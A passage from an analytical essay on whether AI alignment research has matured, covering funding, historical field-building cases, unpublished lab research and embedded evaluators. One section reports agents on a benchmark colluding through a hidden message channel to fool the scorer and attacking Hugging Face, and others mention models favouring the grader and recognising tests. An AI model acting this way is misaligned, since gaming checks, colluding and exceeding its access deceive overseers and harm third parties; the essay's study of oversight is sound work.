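| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $4M |
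| Total | $541M | $1,780M |

Coefficient Giving's share of these totals falls from 74% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, so the field seems to be getting less dependent on one donor. But the totals count some money twice, because some of these funds give to one another. The forecasts are also rough. Longview's, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, put that donor's grants at a little over $205 million since January 2024. The *Bulletin*'s much higher figure includes a second grant programme, which may explain some of the gap.

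The funds also outnumber the donors behind them. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's from Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets its first money from Moskovitz, Tallinn and others. The biggest newcomer that year is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the field has become less dependent on Moskovitz partly by becoming dependent on the fortunes of a frontier laboratory.

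The grantees know relying on one donor is a weakness. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source, so a dollar from another donor can lead to about one more dollar from Coefficient Giving's main backer. Grants from other donors can therefore increase what Coefficient Giving gives as well as replace it.

Governments and companies are an alternative to philanthropy, though a modest one by McAleese's count. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest technical employer on his list, with 50 people. With one person at the British research agency ARIA and 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, governments and companies employ 141 of the 620 technical staff, or 23%. The list probably understates the companies. It includes 30 people at Google DeepMind, whose 2025 safety agenda alone has 30 authors. On the non-technical side,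 the European AI Office, the UK institute and its American counterpart employ 85 of 489 people, or 17%. Most of the rest work at non-profits, universities and start-ups. Transformer reports that American federal research agencies have little interest in alignment, which leaves many of those groups looking to private donors.

A government salary doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, so a government institute is somewhat better evidence of outside acceptance than a new non-profit. But ministers may have set up their institutes because they were convinced of the danger, even if they weren't convinced by the research. Company spending is harder to judge, since companies seldom publish what they spend on safety. When a company pays for a method because it improves the company's products, as with training from human feedback, that is evidence that the method works for that purpose.

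### Molecular biology

Field-builders like to cite the Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology. Under Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed its work in the natural sciences, the foundation ran a programme in experimental biology from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Weaver is usually credited with naming molecular biology in 1938.

*Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) describes how Weaver paid physicists, chemists and mathematicians to use their instruments to study living things. He also funded international workshops and year-long stays for young Europeans in leading laboratories. The foundation helped many scientists who fled the Nazis settle abroad. One Rockefeller fellow, the Berlin physicist Max Delbrück, went to the California Institute of Technology and later led one of the field's main groups.

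In 1945, molecular biology's growth did not show that its results had convinced people. The field had a name, fellowships, conferences and expensive laboratories, but *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* notes that scientists who moved into it in the mid-1940s still thought of the move as a gamble. The results that made the field famous came later. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, two years after Weaver's programme ended. In the early 1960s, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first words of the genetic code at the National Institutes of Health, an American government laboratory. European governments began planning their own molecular biology institutes around 1960.

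Inferring maturity from philanthropic growth would have turned out to be right for molecular biology, but it would have given the same answer if nobody had ever found the double helix. Shared standards and widely usable instruments were better signs. After the war, many laboratories adopted the bacterium *Escherichia coli* as a standard organism, and even researchers who studied something else judged their results against it. By the late 1950s, any trained laboratory could use the main instruments, which at first only a few teams could build and run. A foundation can buy an ultracentrifuge more easily than it can get rival laboratories to agree on what the machine has shown.

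Historians disagree about how much credit the Rockefeller Foundation deserves for molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable claims in *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* that the foundation rooted the field "almost singlehandedly", an account likely to appeal to donors. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, takes up the opposing view of the historian Pnina Abir-Am, who argued that the foundation sped up the life sciences' turn towards molecules but didn't directly bring about molecular biology. If Abir-Am is right, even in the best-known case of philanthropy funding a field early, the money only sped up a change that was already under way.

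### Law and economics

Law and economics, which studies how legal rules change people's incentives, had a more mixed outcome. Its founding works include Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost*, published in 1960, and Richard Posner's textbook from the early 1970s. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative American donor, then paid for programmes, fellowships and research at leading law schools. It also supported Henry Manne's short courses in economics for judges. The foundation closed in 2005 after choosing to spend all its money, but leading law schools still teach the subject.

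Part of law and economics, a field the Olin Foundation funded, won over people with no sympathy for Olin's politics. For example, a lawyer of any politics can use the negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, long before Olin's grants. Suppose a guard rail in a warehouse would cost $500 a year, and without it there is a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $100,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year, more than the rail costs, so an owner who leaves it out is negligent.

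Posner also claimed that judges should generally aim to maximise society's wealth. Philosophers of law such as Ronald Dworkin strongly opposed this, and many legal scholars still reject it. Someone counting professorships would have recorded one success and missed that outsiders had accepted a set of tools but disputed the philosophy that came with them. The same could happen to alignment if companies adopt its methods but reject alignment researchers' worries about superintelligence.

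### How a movement wins posts

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, explain how a group of scholars can win posts and prestige for a disputed programme. They treat intellectual change as something like a social movement, with members who organise, recruit and compete for scarce resources. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, summarises their four propositions:

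- A movement is more likely to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed if it can get money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed if it has places where members can spend time with possible recruits.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that fits the concerns of the people it wants to win over.

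Alignment fits all four propositions reasonably well. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, started a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016, and the field can meet recruits through MATS and the student groups. Describing the work as a way to make products reliable appeals to companies that would ignore warnings about extinction. A donor can pay for the resources and meeting places directly, and can help with the other two, prominent supporters and a persuasive message, by paying well-known scholars and good writers. None of the propositions requires the movement's ideas to be true.

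Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not enough, and that the winning ones have champions who build alliances for them. The theory's propositions are a starting point, since they come from selected cases and not a systematic survey. Frickel wanted studies comparing many movements, because a single case is weak evidence of what usually happens. The theory therefore shows how money could produce alignment's growth, but not that it did.

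The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the interview on its website. When Muehlhauser asked who might use the theory, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. So people in at least one alignment organisation were reading the sociology of field-building several years before most of the money arrived.

### The culture that the money supports

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, looking at its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), concern for the far future and fear of extinction now form one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. A student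 joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the community's forums, and each step strengthens the beliefs that lead to the next.

The study explains how a community could trust its own findings too easily, but it can't show that the findings are wrong, because people can believe true things for social reasons. It also looks at forums, career advice and prizes, which favours its conclusion because these are where effective altruists are most likely to meet one another. An outsider who takes up an alignment method may never use them. The description "one coherent community" is also hard to reconcile with the disputes between schools over whether human feedback solves anything, though people can share moral convictions and still disagree about methods.

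The study has drawn few substantive replies. In a short LessWrong thread about it, one commenter complained about large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point, and nobody discussed the argument. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* accepts the study's account, but also traces the fear of machines that escape human control to an essay Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960, so at least the fear predates the donors.

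The best support for Ahmed and colleagues comes from reporting on how topics rise and fall. In Transformer's article, Hendrycks blames the enthusiasm for interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The article also quotes Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why university language researchers took up the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks has his own agenda, and Saphra and Wiegreffe were partly joking, but both remarks describe how a topic can spread without any result persuading anyone.

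### Three checks

Growth becomes better evidence when it continues where the patron's money doesn't reach. A judge can look for this in three places.

One sign of maturity is research by people the patrons don't pay. The conference count includes a search of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and donors. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. Even allowing for the count's estimate that it misses about 10% of links to organisations, most safety papers at these conferences now come from outside the funded network.

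But those outsiders have taken up the topic and may not be using the network's results. Across all years, the count includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 9 on AI control and 5 on model organisms, so outside interest seems strongest in the areas closest to ordinary machine learning. To test adoption properly, someone could take 100 papers by unfunded authors and record how many build on a funded group's result and how many only mention one.

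Another test is what researchers do when a grant ends. Alignment has had one large case. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, became a major donor in 2022, and his company was bankrupt by the end of that year. Ahmed and colleagues later found the community "still going strong". Other donors remained, however, which weakens this evidence. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about AI. After the bankruptcy, the prize announcement included advice to save entries for Open Philanthropy's contest the next year. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes four newer funds that were committing between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in total, some of it for other causes.

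Closures of individual groups may be more informative. McAleese's list includes three technical groups that closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an alignment group at New York University. Someone could check whether the people who left still publish on alignment two years later, and who pays them. People who continue in an ordinary university post, or in their spare time, are better evidence of maturity than those who move to another grantee. Three closures among 70 organisations is a low rate, but a search for existing groups would easily miss ones that had disappeared.

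The last place to look is the list of grants, which shows that patrons sometimes pay people who disagree with them. Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays on its own assumptions about AI and received 135 entries. It separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 to recognise a report on a forecasting tournament as a challenge to Open Philanthropy's worldview. It had earlier recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's other research. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, published an article criticising the field's insularity.

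The sums are small, though. One year of the institute's grants plus the prize comes to about $2.2 million, while Navaie's proposal to reserve at least 5% of safety budgets for attempts at refutation would have required $20 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total. Other grants to critics would raise the first figure. The contest was also mainly about how dangerous AI will be and when, and a donor can welcome doubts about that without paying anyone to test whether the methods it funds work. Someone judging the field's maturity could look at findings that counted against a popular method, such as those on sparse autoencoders, and check the acknowledgments to see who paid for them.

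## Research that frontier laboratories do not publish

Acknowledgments can show who funded a finding only if someone publishes it. If Google DeepMind had not published its team's disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, outsiders would have had less evidence against this popular method.

Unpublished work can make alignment research look either less settled or more settled than it is. If most of the routine puzzle-solving happens inside companies, the public literature will look more speculative and divided than the field is. But someone who knows that companies keep secrets may wrongly assume that they have privately settled the questions everyone else still argues about.

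Suppose alignment researchers complete 200 studies in a year, and companies do not publish 60 of them. Of the 140 published studies, 70, or half, solve a well-defined puzzle. If all 60 unpublished studies also solve puzzles, the true share is 130/200, or 65%. If none does, perhaps because they are mostly failed experiments, it is 70/200, or 35%. The published literature would look the same in both cases, so narrowing the range requires some information about the unpublished studies.

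### Degrees of visibility

Research on frontier models ranges from papers that anyone can check to work that nobody outside a company will see.

| Form | Example | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | The emergent misalignment result in *Nature*, 2026 | Repeat the experiment, which referees have already examined |
| Preprint | OpenAI's 2025 paper on the "toxic persona" feature | Examine the method and repeat parts of it |
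| Laboratory blog | Anthropic's 2026 study of automated researchers | Much the same, but the company alone decides what to include |
| System card or risk report | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra | Compare one company's tests with another's |
| Incident report | The August 2026 reports on the attack on Hugging Face | Learn what happened, but not rerun it |
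| Unreleased work | The training of the main model in that attack | Nothing |

The system card that a company publishes with a new model describes how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added. Readers seldom get enough detail to repeat the tests, but they can see which tests have become routine, such as BBQ for bias.

In a risk report, a company argues that the dangers from its models are under control. The public version of Anthropic's February 2026 report leaves out five passages. METR saw them when it reviewed the section on automated research, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rely on non-public evidence, but readers still can't weigh that evidence themselves.

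### Why companies withhold research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons why a company might not publish safety research. Some of this research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Attackers could study a published defence to learn how to defeat it. Sometimes researchers don't want the work of writing a paper. Anthropic gives similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

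Legal risk is another possible reason not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if evidence shows the company knew how its products could fail. They give this as a reason for companies to avoid research on deliberately misaligned models, but the same risk could also discourage companies from publishing it.

Companies have more reason to withhold research on some topics than on others. According to Delaney and colleagues, interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. Interpretability was the largest category in Arb Research's 2025 catalogue, which may be partly because companies are more willing to publish it.

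The most specific reporting on secrecy is about competition. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Fortune, 2026). Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

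Holding back unflattering results biases the published record toward successes, while an embargo only delays a result. The reports concern generative AI in general and don't show how much alignment research the rules affected. Google DeepMind still published its safety agenda that year.

Secrecy matters for Kuhn's test because people can only imitate a solution they can see. Suppose a firm builds a warehouse agent that reliably lets people switch it off, but keeps the method secret. The firm's own engineers can copy the method, so it may be an exemplar for them, but it isn't one for the field because nobody at a rival firm can check that it works or adapt it to a delivery robot.

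Something similar happened in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out how to encrypt a message with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997. Meanwhile Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method and published it in 1978, and academic cryptographers built on their version. An outsider judging the field in 1975 would have underestimated what was known, but correctly concluded that academic cryptographers had no such method to build on.

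The AI companies might share one hidden paradigm, or each might have its own. People who change jobs can carry methods with them, so know-how may spread between companies faster than a reader of their papers would think. According to Fortune, Zeki, which studies where AI researchers go to work, found that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But these figures cover all kinds of AI work, not only alignment, and a newcomer can teach colleagues a technique without persuading them that it solves the right problem.

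### Counting what companies publish

Delaney and colleagues tried to map the safety research of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

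The survey found 80 papers, or about 2.6 a month for the three companies together. Work on improving human feedback made up 39% of them, interpretability 24%, robustness 13% and safety evaluations 11%. One paper was on model organisms, and none were on AI control or the safety of many interacting systems.

The count depends on how the search was done. IAPS's web page for the study gives the original total of 61 papers, which rose by 31% after the team fixed code that had wrongly excluded relevant ones. The search also missed *Melting Pot 2.0*, a set of DeepMind tests of how AI systems cooperate, because its title contained none of the search terms. The larger limitation, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, is that they counted only papers, so the total omits work that companies never released or described only in other formats.

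To allow for this, they asked how far each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to stay reluctant to work on model organisms, partly because a deliberately misaligned model could alarm the public. Within a year, OpenAI's researchers published their study of emergent misalignment, in which they trained models to misbehave. Since incentives were a poor guide to OpenAI's published research, they may also be a poor guide to its unpublished research.

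The forecast for control was more accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed that it was promising. The only paper they knew of that was explicitly about control came from outside the three companies, and in 2025 Anthropic recommended research on control. If company researchers were far ahead of the public literature, ideas would probably flow mostly from the companies to outsiders. Still, companies may have been doing similar work privately under another name.

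Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) made a larger count in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers (12.5%) among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites came from the IAPS collection, so the two counts aren't independent. The rest came from OpenAlex, which misses most company blogs.

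Neither count shows whether companies hide a larger share of their alignment research in 2026 than they did in 2022. Google DeepMind's reported rules would have raised the share, while the new incident reports would have lowered it. A company could answer this for its own research by publishing how many internal safety studies it finished and how many it released each year, which would reveal very little about their content.

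### What the Hugging Face investigation uncovered

Incident reports can expose work that a company had no plan to publish. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages through an internal software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

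To check whether OpenAI's records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But the message log also came from OpenAI, so the check couldn't detect messages missing from both the log and the transcripts.

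The investigators' findings also depended on which records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it added 1,196, some of them duplicates, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report after each return visit. A company's choice of records can therefore shape an outside report even when the company is cooperating.

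The investigation gives some evidence against a hidden solution. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, yet agents could still set one up in July. Accidents also happen in mature branches of engineering, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked a reliable method. But engineers in a mature field can usually trace an accident to its cause, and the investigators had no chance to try, because their agreement with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation that traced such behaviour to particular training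 runs could take weeks or months.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside team hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a replication.

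There may be many more incidents than OpenAI has reported. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had released six reports of misaligned behaviour in September. The 80 is an allegation, and the two numbers may count different things. Still, a lawsuit could reveal records that a company would never volunteer.

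### What embedded evaluators could show

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model are not enough because a model can do harm inside the company before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

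The first arrangements vary widely. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, with access like that of the company's own risk teams | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture |
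| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, within agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, with staff chosen by OpenAI |
| Transluce, a research laboratory | OpenAI | Review the company's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and staff |
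| Goodfire, an interpretability company | OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, dismisses the idea that the programme is independent. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme breaks the pledge, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

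The rules on what evaluators may publish will affect how much outsiders learn. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

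Transluce's review may be the most useful of these projects for judging whether alignment has a paradigm. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and publish their findings. If the internal tests are much better than the public ones, outsiders have been underrating the field. METR will work inside two rival companies, so it could see whether they use the same methods, though confidentiality may prevent it from reporting this.

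*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier joint finding with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. Researchers needed access to the model during training to see this progression, which a test of the finished model alone would not have shown.

But companies choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have other business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These arrangements also leave out Google DeepMind, the company whose publication rules have been reported in the most detail.

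Evaluators' job is to judge risk, so they have little reason to record which projects a company abandoned or whether its researchers agree about theory. Their reports also can't replace publication. Other researchers might learn from a report that a company's monitor works, but they can't use or improve the monitor until the company explains how it was built.

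## Reaching one judgment when the signs disagree

Even if every company published all its safety research, the signs of maturity in alignment would still conflict. The field has a new journal with no published papers, and a training method that nearly everyone copies but many researchers think misses the real problem. Counting the signs for and against maturity doesn't help, because the total depends on how finely someone has divided them. For example, teaching counts three times if a judge lists textbooks, courses and reading groups separately, but only once if the judge groups them together.

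### The attempt on cognitive science

Cognitive science studies the mind by drawing on psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. Its founders wanted to combine these into one integrated science. In *What Happened to Cognitive Science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez and five colleagues used four indicators to find out whether that had happened. The table follows Bender's account in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (2019) and the replies of other cognitive scientists.

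| Indicator | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' departments | All 1,020 articles in the journal *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Psychology dominates, and anthropology is almost absent |
| Citations | The journals that *Cognitive Science* cited and that cited it in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Psychology dominates again |
| Training of university staff | The subjects in which cognitive science staff took their doctorates | Many psychologists, no anthropologists |
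| Curricula | The courses that degree programmes require | No common core, and no required course in anthropology |

Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". *Topics in Cognitive Science* then published eleven commentaries on their paper.

Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, accepted that psychology was the most prominent discipline in the field but denied that the field had failed. He objected to the way Núñez and colleagues had grouped the journals. Their method joins the most similar journals first, then joins the resulting groups until all the journals are on one tree. A journal that draws equally on linguistics and psychology can sit on only one branch, so the tree doesn't show the kind of mixing that cognitive science was supposed to produce. Schunn also noticed that between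 2000 and 2014 the core cognitive science journals had formed a tighter group and moved further from the traditional psychology journals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychology was absorbing the field.

Bender looked at *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes collections of articles on chosen themes. Of 442 contributions to these collections between 2009 and 2018, 55 (12%) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But the journal's editors, as Bender explains, deliberately seek out articles on neglected subjects, so the 12% mostly reflects their choices.

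Bender makes a stronger point about citations, which can miss a discipline's influence. One anthropological article in *Cognitive Science* cites 51 sources, more than half of them from anthropology, but only two come from anthropology journals, because anthropologists publish so much in books. An idea's success can also hide its origins, as when cognitive scientists use distributed cognition (the idea that thinking can be spread across people and tools) without remembering that it came partly from anthropology. Alignment has the same two problems, since theorists post much of their work on forums and mainstream machine learning has adopted training from human feedback.

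Other commentators rejected the standard itself. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, denied that the field needs a single cohesive theory. According to *A Response to Núñez et al.'s “What Happened to Cognitive Science?”* (2019), the criteria don't fit the field, which is thriving in research and teaching. Núñez and colleagues replied in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'* that disciplines can cooperate without merging, and that those in cognitive science have never merged. A co-author of the original study and one of its critics continued the discussion the next year at a conference session, *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and Bender, 2020).

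Núñez and colleagues have the better case by the founders' own standard, because the replies mostly defend the lack of a common core instead of producing one. But Núñez and colleagues have not shown that cognitive science failed at studying the mind, which is what "failed" suggests to most readers. The two sides largely agree about the data but not about what would count as failure, which nobody had settled beforehand.

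### Counting a shared cause once

The four indicators used by Núñez and colleagues agreed, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Schunn points out that people trained in psychology know its literature best and are more likely to cite it. The authors' departments, their citations and the training of university staff may therefore all reflect the fact that most cognitive scientists are psychologists.

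Suppose one in five young fields is mature, so the odds that a given one is mature are 1 to 4. A judge finds three signs in one of these fields, each three times as common in mature fields as in immature ones.

- If the signs are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.
- If one donor paid for all three and they always arrive together, they are worth no more than one sign. The odds are 3 to 4, or 43%.
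- In between, suppose that once a field has the first sign, each of the others turns up in 90% of mature fields and 80% of immature ones. Each then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the probability is 49%.

Most of the changes in alignment since 2022 have one of two likely causes.

| Changes since 2022 | Likely shared cause | What would count separately |
|---|---|---|
| More courses, training programmes and institutes, and a new journal | Money from a few donors | Universities paying for alignment posts from their ordinary budgets |
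| Similar agendas, course topics, software and vocabulary | The move to language models | Researchers in one school using another school's results |

Signs can be accurate even when they share a cause. The move to language models may have helped the schools agree, but a judge who has counted it under open problems shouldn't count it again under methods and citations.

### Weights and thresholds

The same arithmetic determines how much weight each sign gets. Suppose nine in ten mature fields have a solved problem that rival schools copy, but only one in ten immature fields does. Finding no such problem then divides the odds that a field is mature by nine. If the field also has five institutions, each so easy to set up with funding that it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, together they multiply the odds by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. The combined effect is to multiply the odds by 1.6/9, leaving them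 at less than a fifth of where they started, even though five signs favor maturity and only one counts against it.

For some signs, absence is much stronger evidence than presence. Suppose 95% of mature fields and 70% of immature ones have an agreed basic vocabulary. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a field is mature by about 1.4, while finding none divides them by six. In practice, a judge has to estimate these percentages from the history of other fields, and should then change them to see whether the verdict changes. If doubling the weight of one sign reverses the verdict, the judge should say so.

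Choosing a threshold is harder. Núñez and colleagues took theirs from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a successful research programme has a "hard core" of shared assumptions and keeps predicting new facts. Schunn replied that cognitive psychology might fail a test of shared content too. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied forgetting in 1880, and psychologists still dispute whether it happens mostly because memories decay or because they interfere with one another. Introductory physics courses, by contrast, mostly teach material more than a century old. Bender was not even sure that a random sample of biologists would agree on questions and methods more than cognitive scientists do. A threshold that most working sciences fail can't show that one of them is unusually immature, so it helps to test any threshold first on fields whose status nobody doubts.

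The standard for each sign has to be set before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise, a sceptic who demanded an alignment journal in 2022 could now demand published papers, and later demand that people cite them. An enthusiast could lower the standard by asking for an agreed explanation of emergent misalignment and then settling for evidence that many teams can reproduce it.

Kuhn's test from 1969, that a mature paradigm supplies puzzles and clues to their solution, has the advantage that he wrote it decades before anyone could have adjusted it to suit alignment. It can be turned into two thresholds:

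- A part of alignment has a paradigm if newcomers regularly take a recognised problem, solve it by adapting an earlier solution, and convince people outside their own group that the answer is right.
- Alignment as a whole has a paradigm if schools that disagreed in 2022 now start from the same solved problem.

Franklin's electricians pass the second test, even with Symmer's followers among them. Cognitive science probably passes the first in places and fails the second.

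### No paradigm, several, or two rivals

With two thresholds, a field can pass one and fail the other. Margaret Masterman, who complained about the many meanings of "paradigm", also complained that Kuhn had treated different conditions of a field as one. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), she separated three:

- **No paradigm.** People are just beginning to think about a subject. They collect whatever facts are easy to find, and their discussions are hard to tell apart from philosophy.
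- **Several paradigms.** Each group has a working technique and solves puzzles with it, sometimes at a high level. But each technique covers much less than the subject people set out to study, and the techniques define that subject in conflicting ways. Researchers make progress locally and go on arguing about fundamentals.
- **Two rival paradigms.** An established paradigm is in trouble and a challenger competes to replace it, as happens just before a scientific revolution.

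Masterman, who worked on the computer analysis of language, thought the psychological, social and information sciences had several paradigms. She thought this ends when somebody finds a deeper, perhaps cruder, technique that gets closer to what is central in the subject and makes the others look like side issues.

Describing alignment as having several paradigms accounts for some facts that calling it "pre-paradigmatic" leaves out. Students can reproduce a result on linear probes and theorists can extend a theorem about world models, which would be odd in a field with no paradigm. But neither achievement helps the other group much. The field also has the conflicting definitions that Masterman described, since Jha and colleagues identified three meanings of "alignment".

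The two camps that disagree about why narrow training causes general misbehaviour run the same experiments and accept the same measurements, so they look less like rival paradigms than like the early electrical researchers who argued over whether electricity was one fluid or two. The quarrel between theorists and experimenters doesn't look like a revolution, which needs an established paradigm to overthrow.

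Masterman gives no rule for distinguishing a field with several paradigms from a single science with several specialties. Polymer chemists and catalysis chemists use different techniques, but they can appeal to the same account of the chemical bond. When an interpretability researcher and a decision theorist disagree about whether a result is progress in alignment, it isn't clear what they could both appeal to.

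### What people in the field have concluded

A writer on the Alignment Forum made the most careful case against seeking one paradigm in 2021. Someone who reads a new paper in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, doesn't need to know who wrote it, because the paper will prove one of a few familiar types of result. Readers of a new alignment post had to guess its meaning from the author's school. The writer agreed that this was a weakness but thought both obvious remedies were bad:

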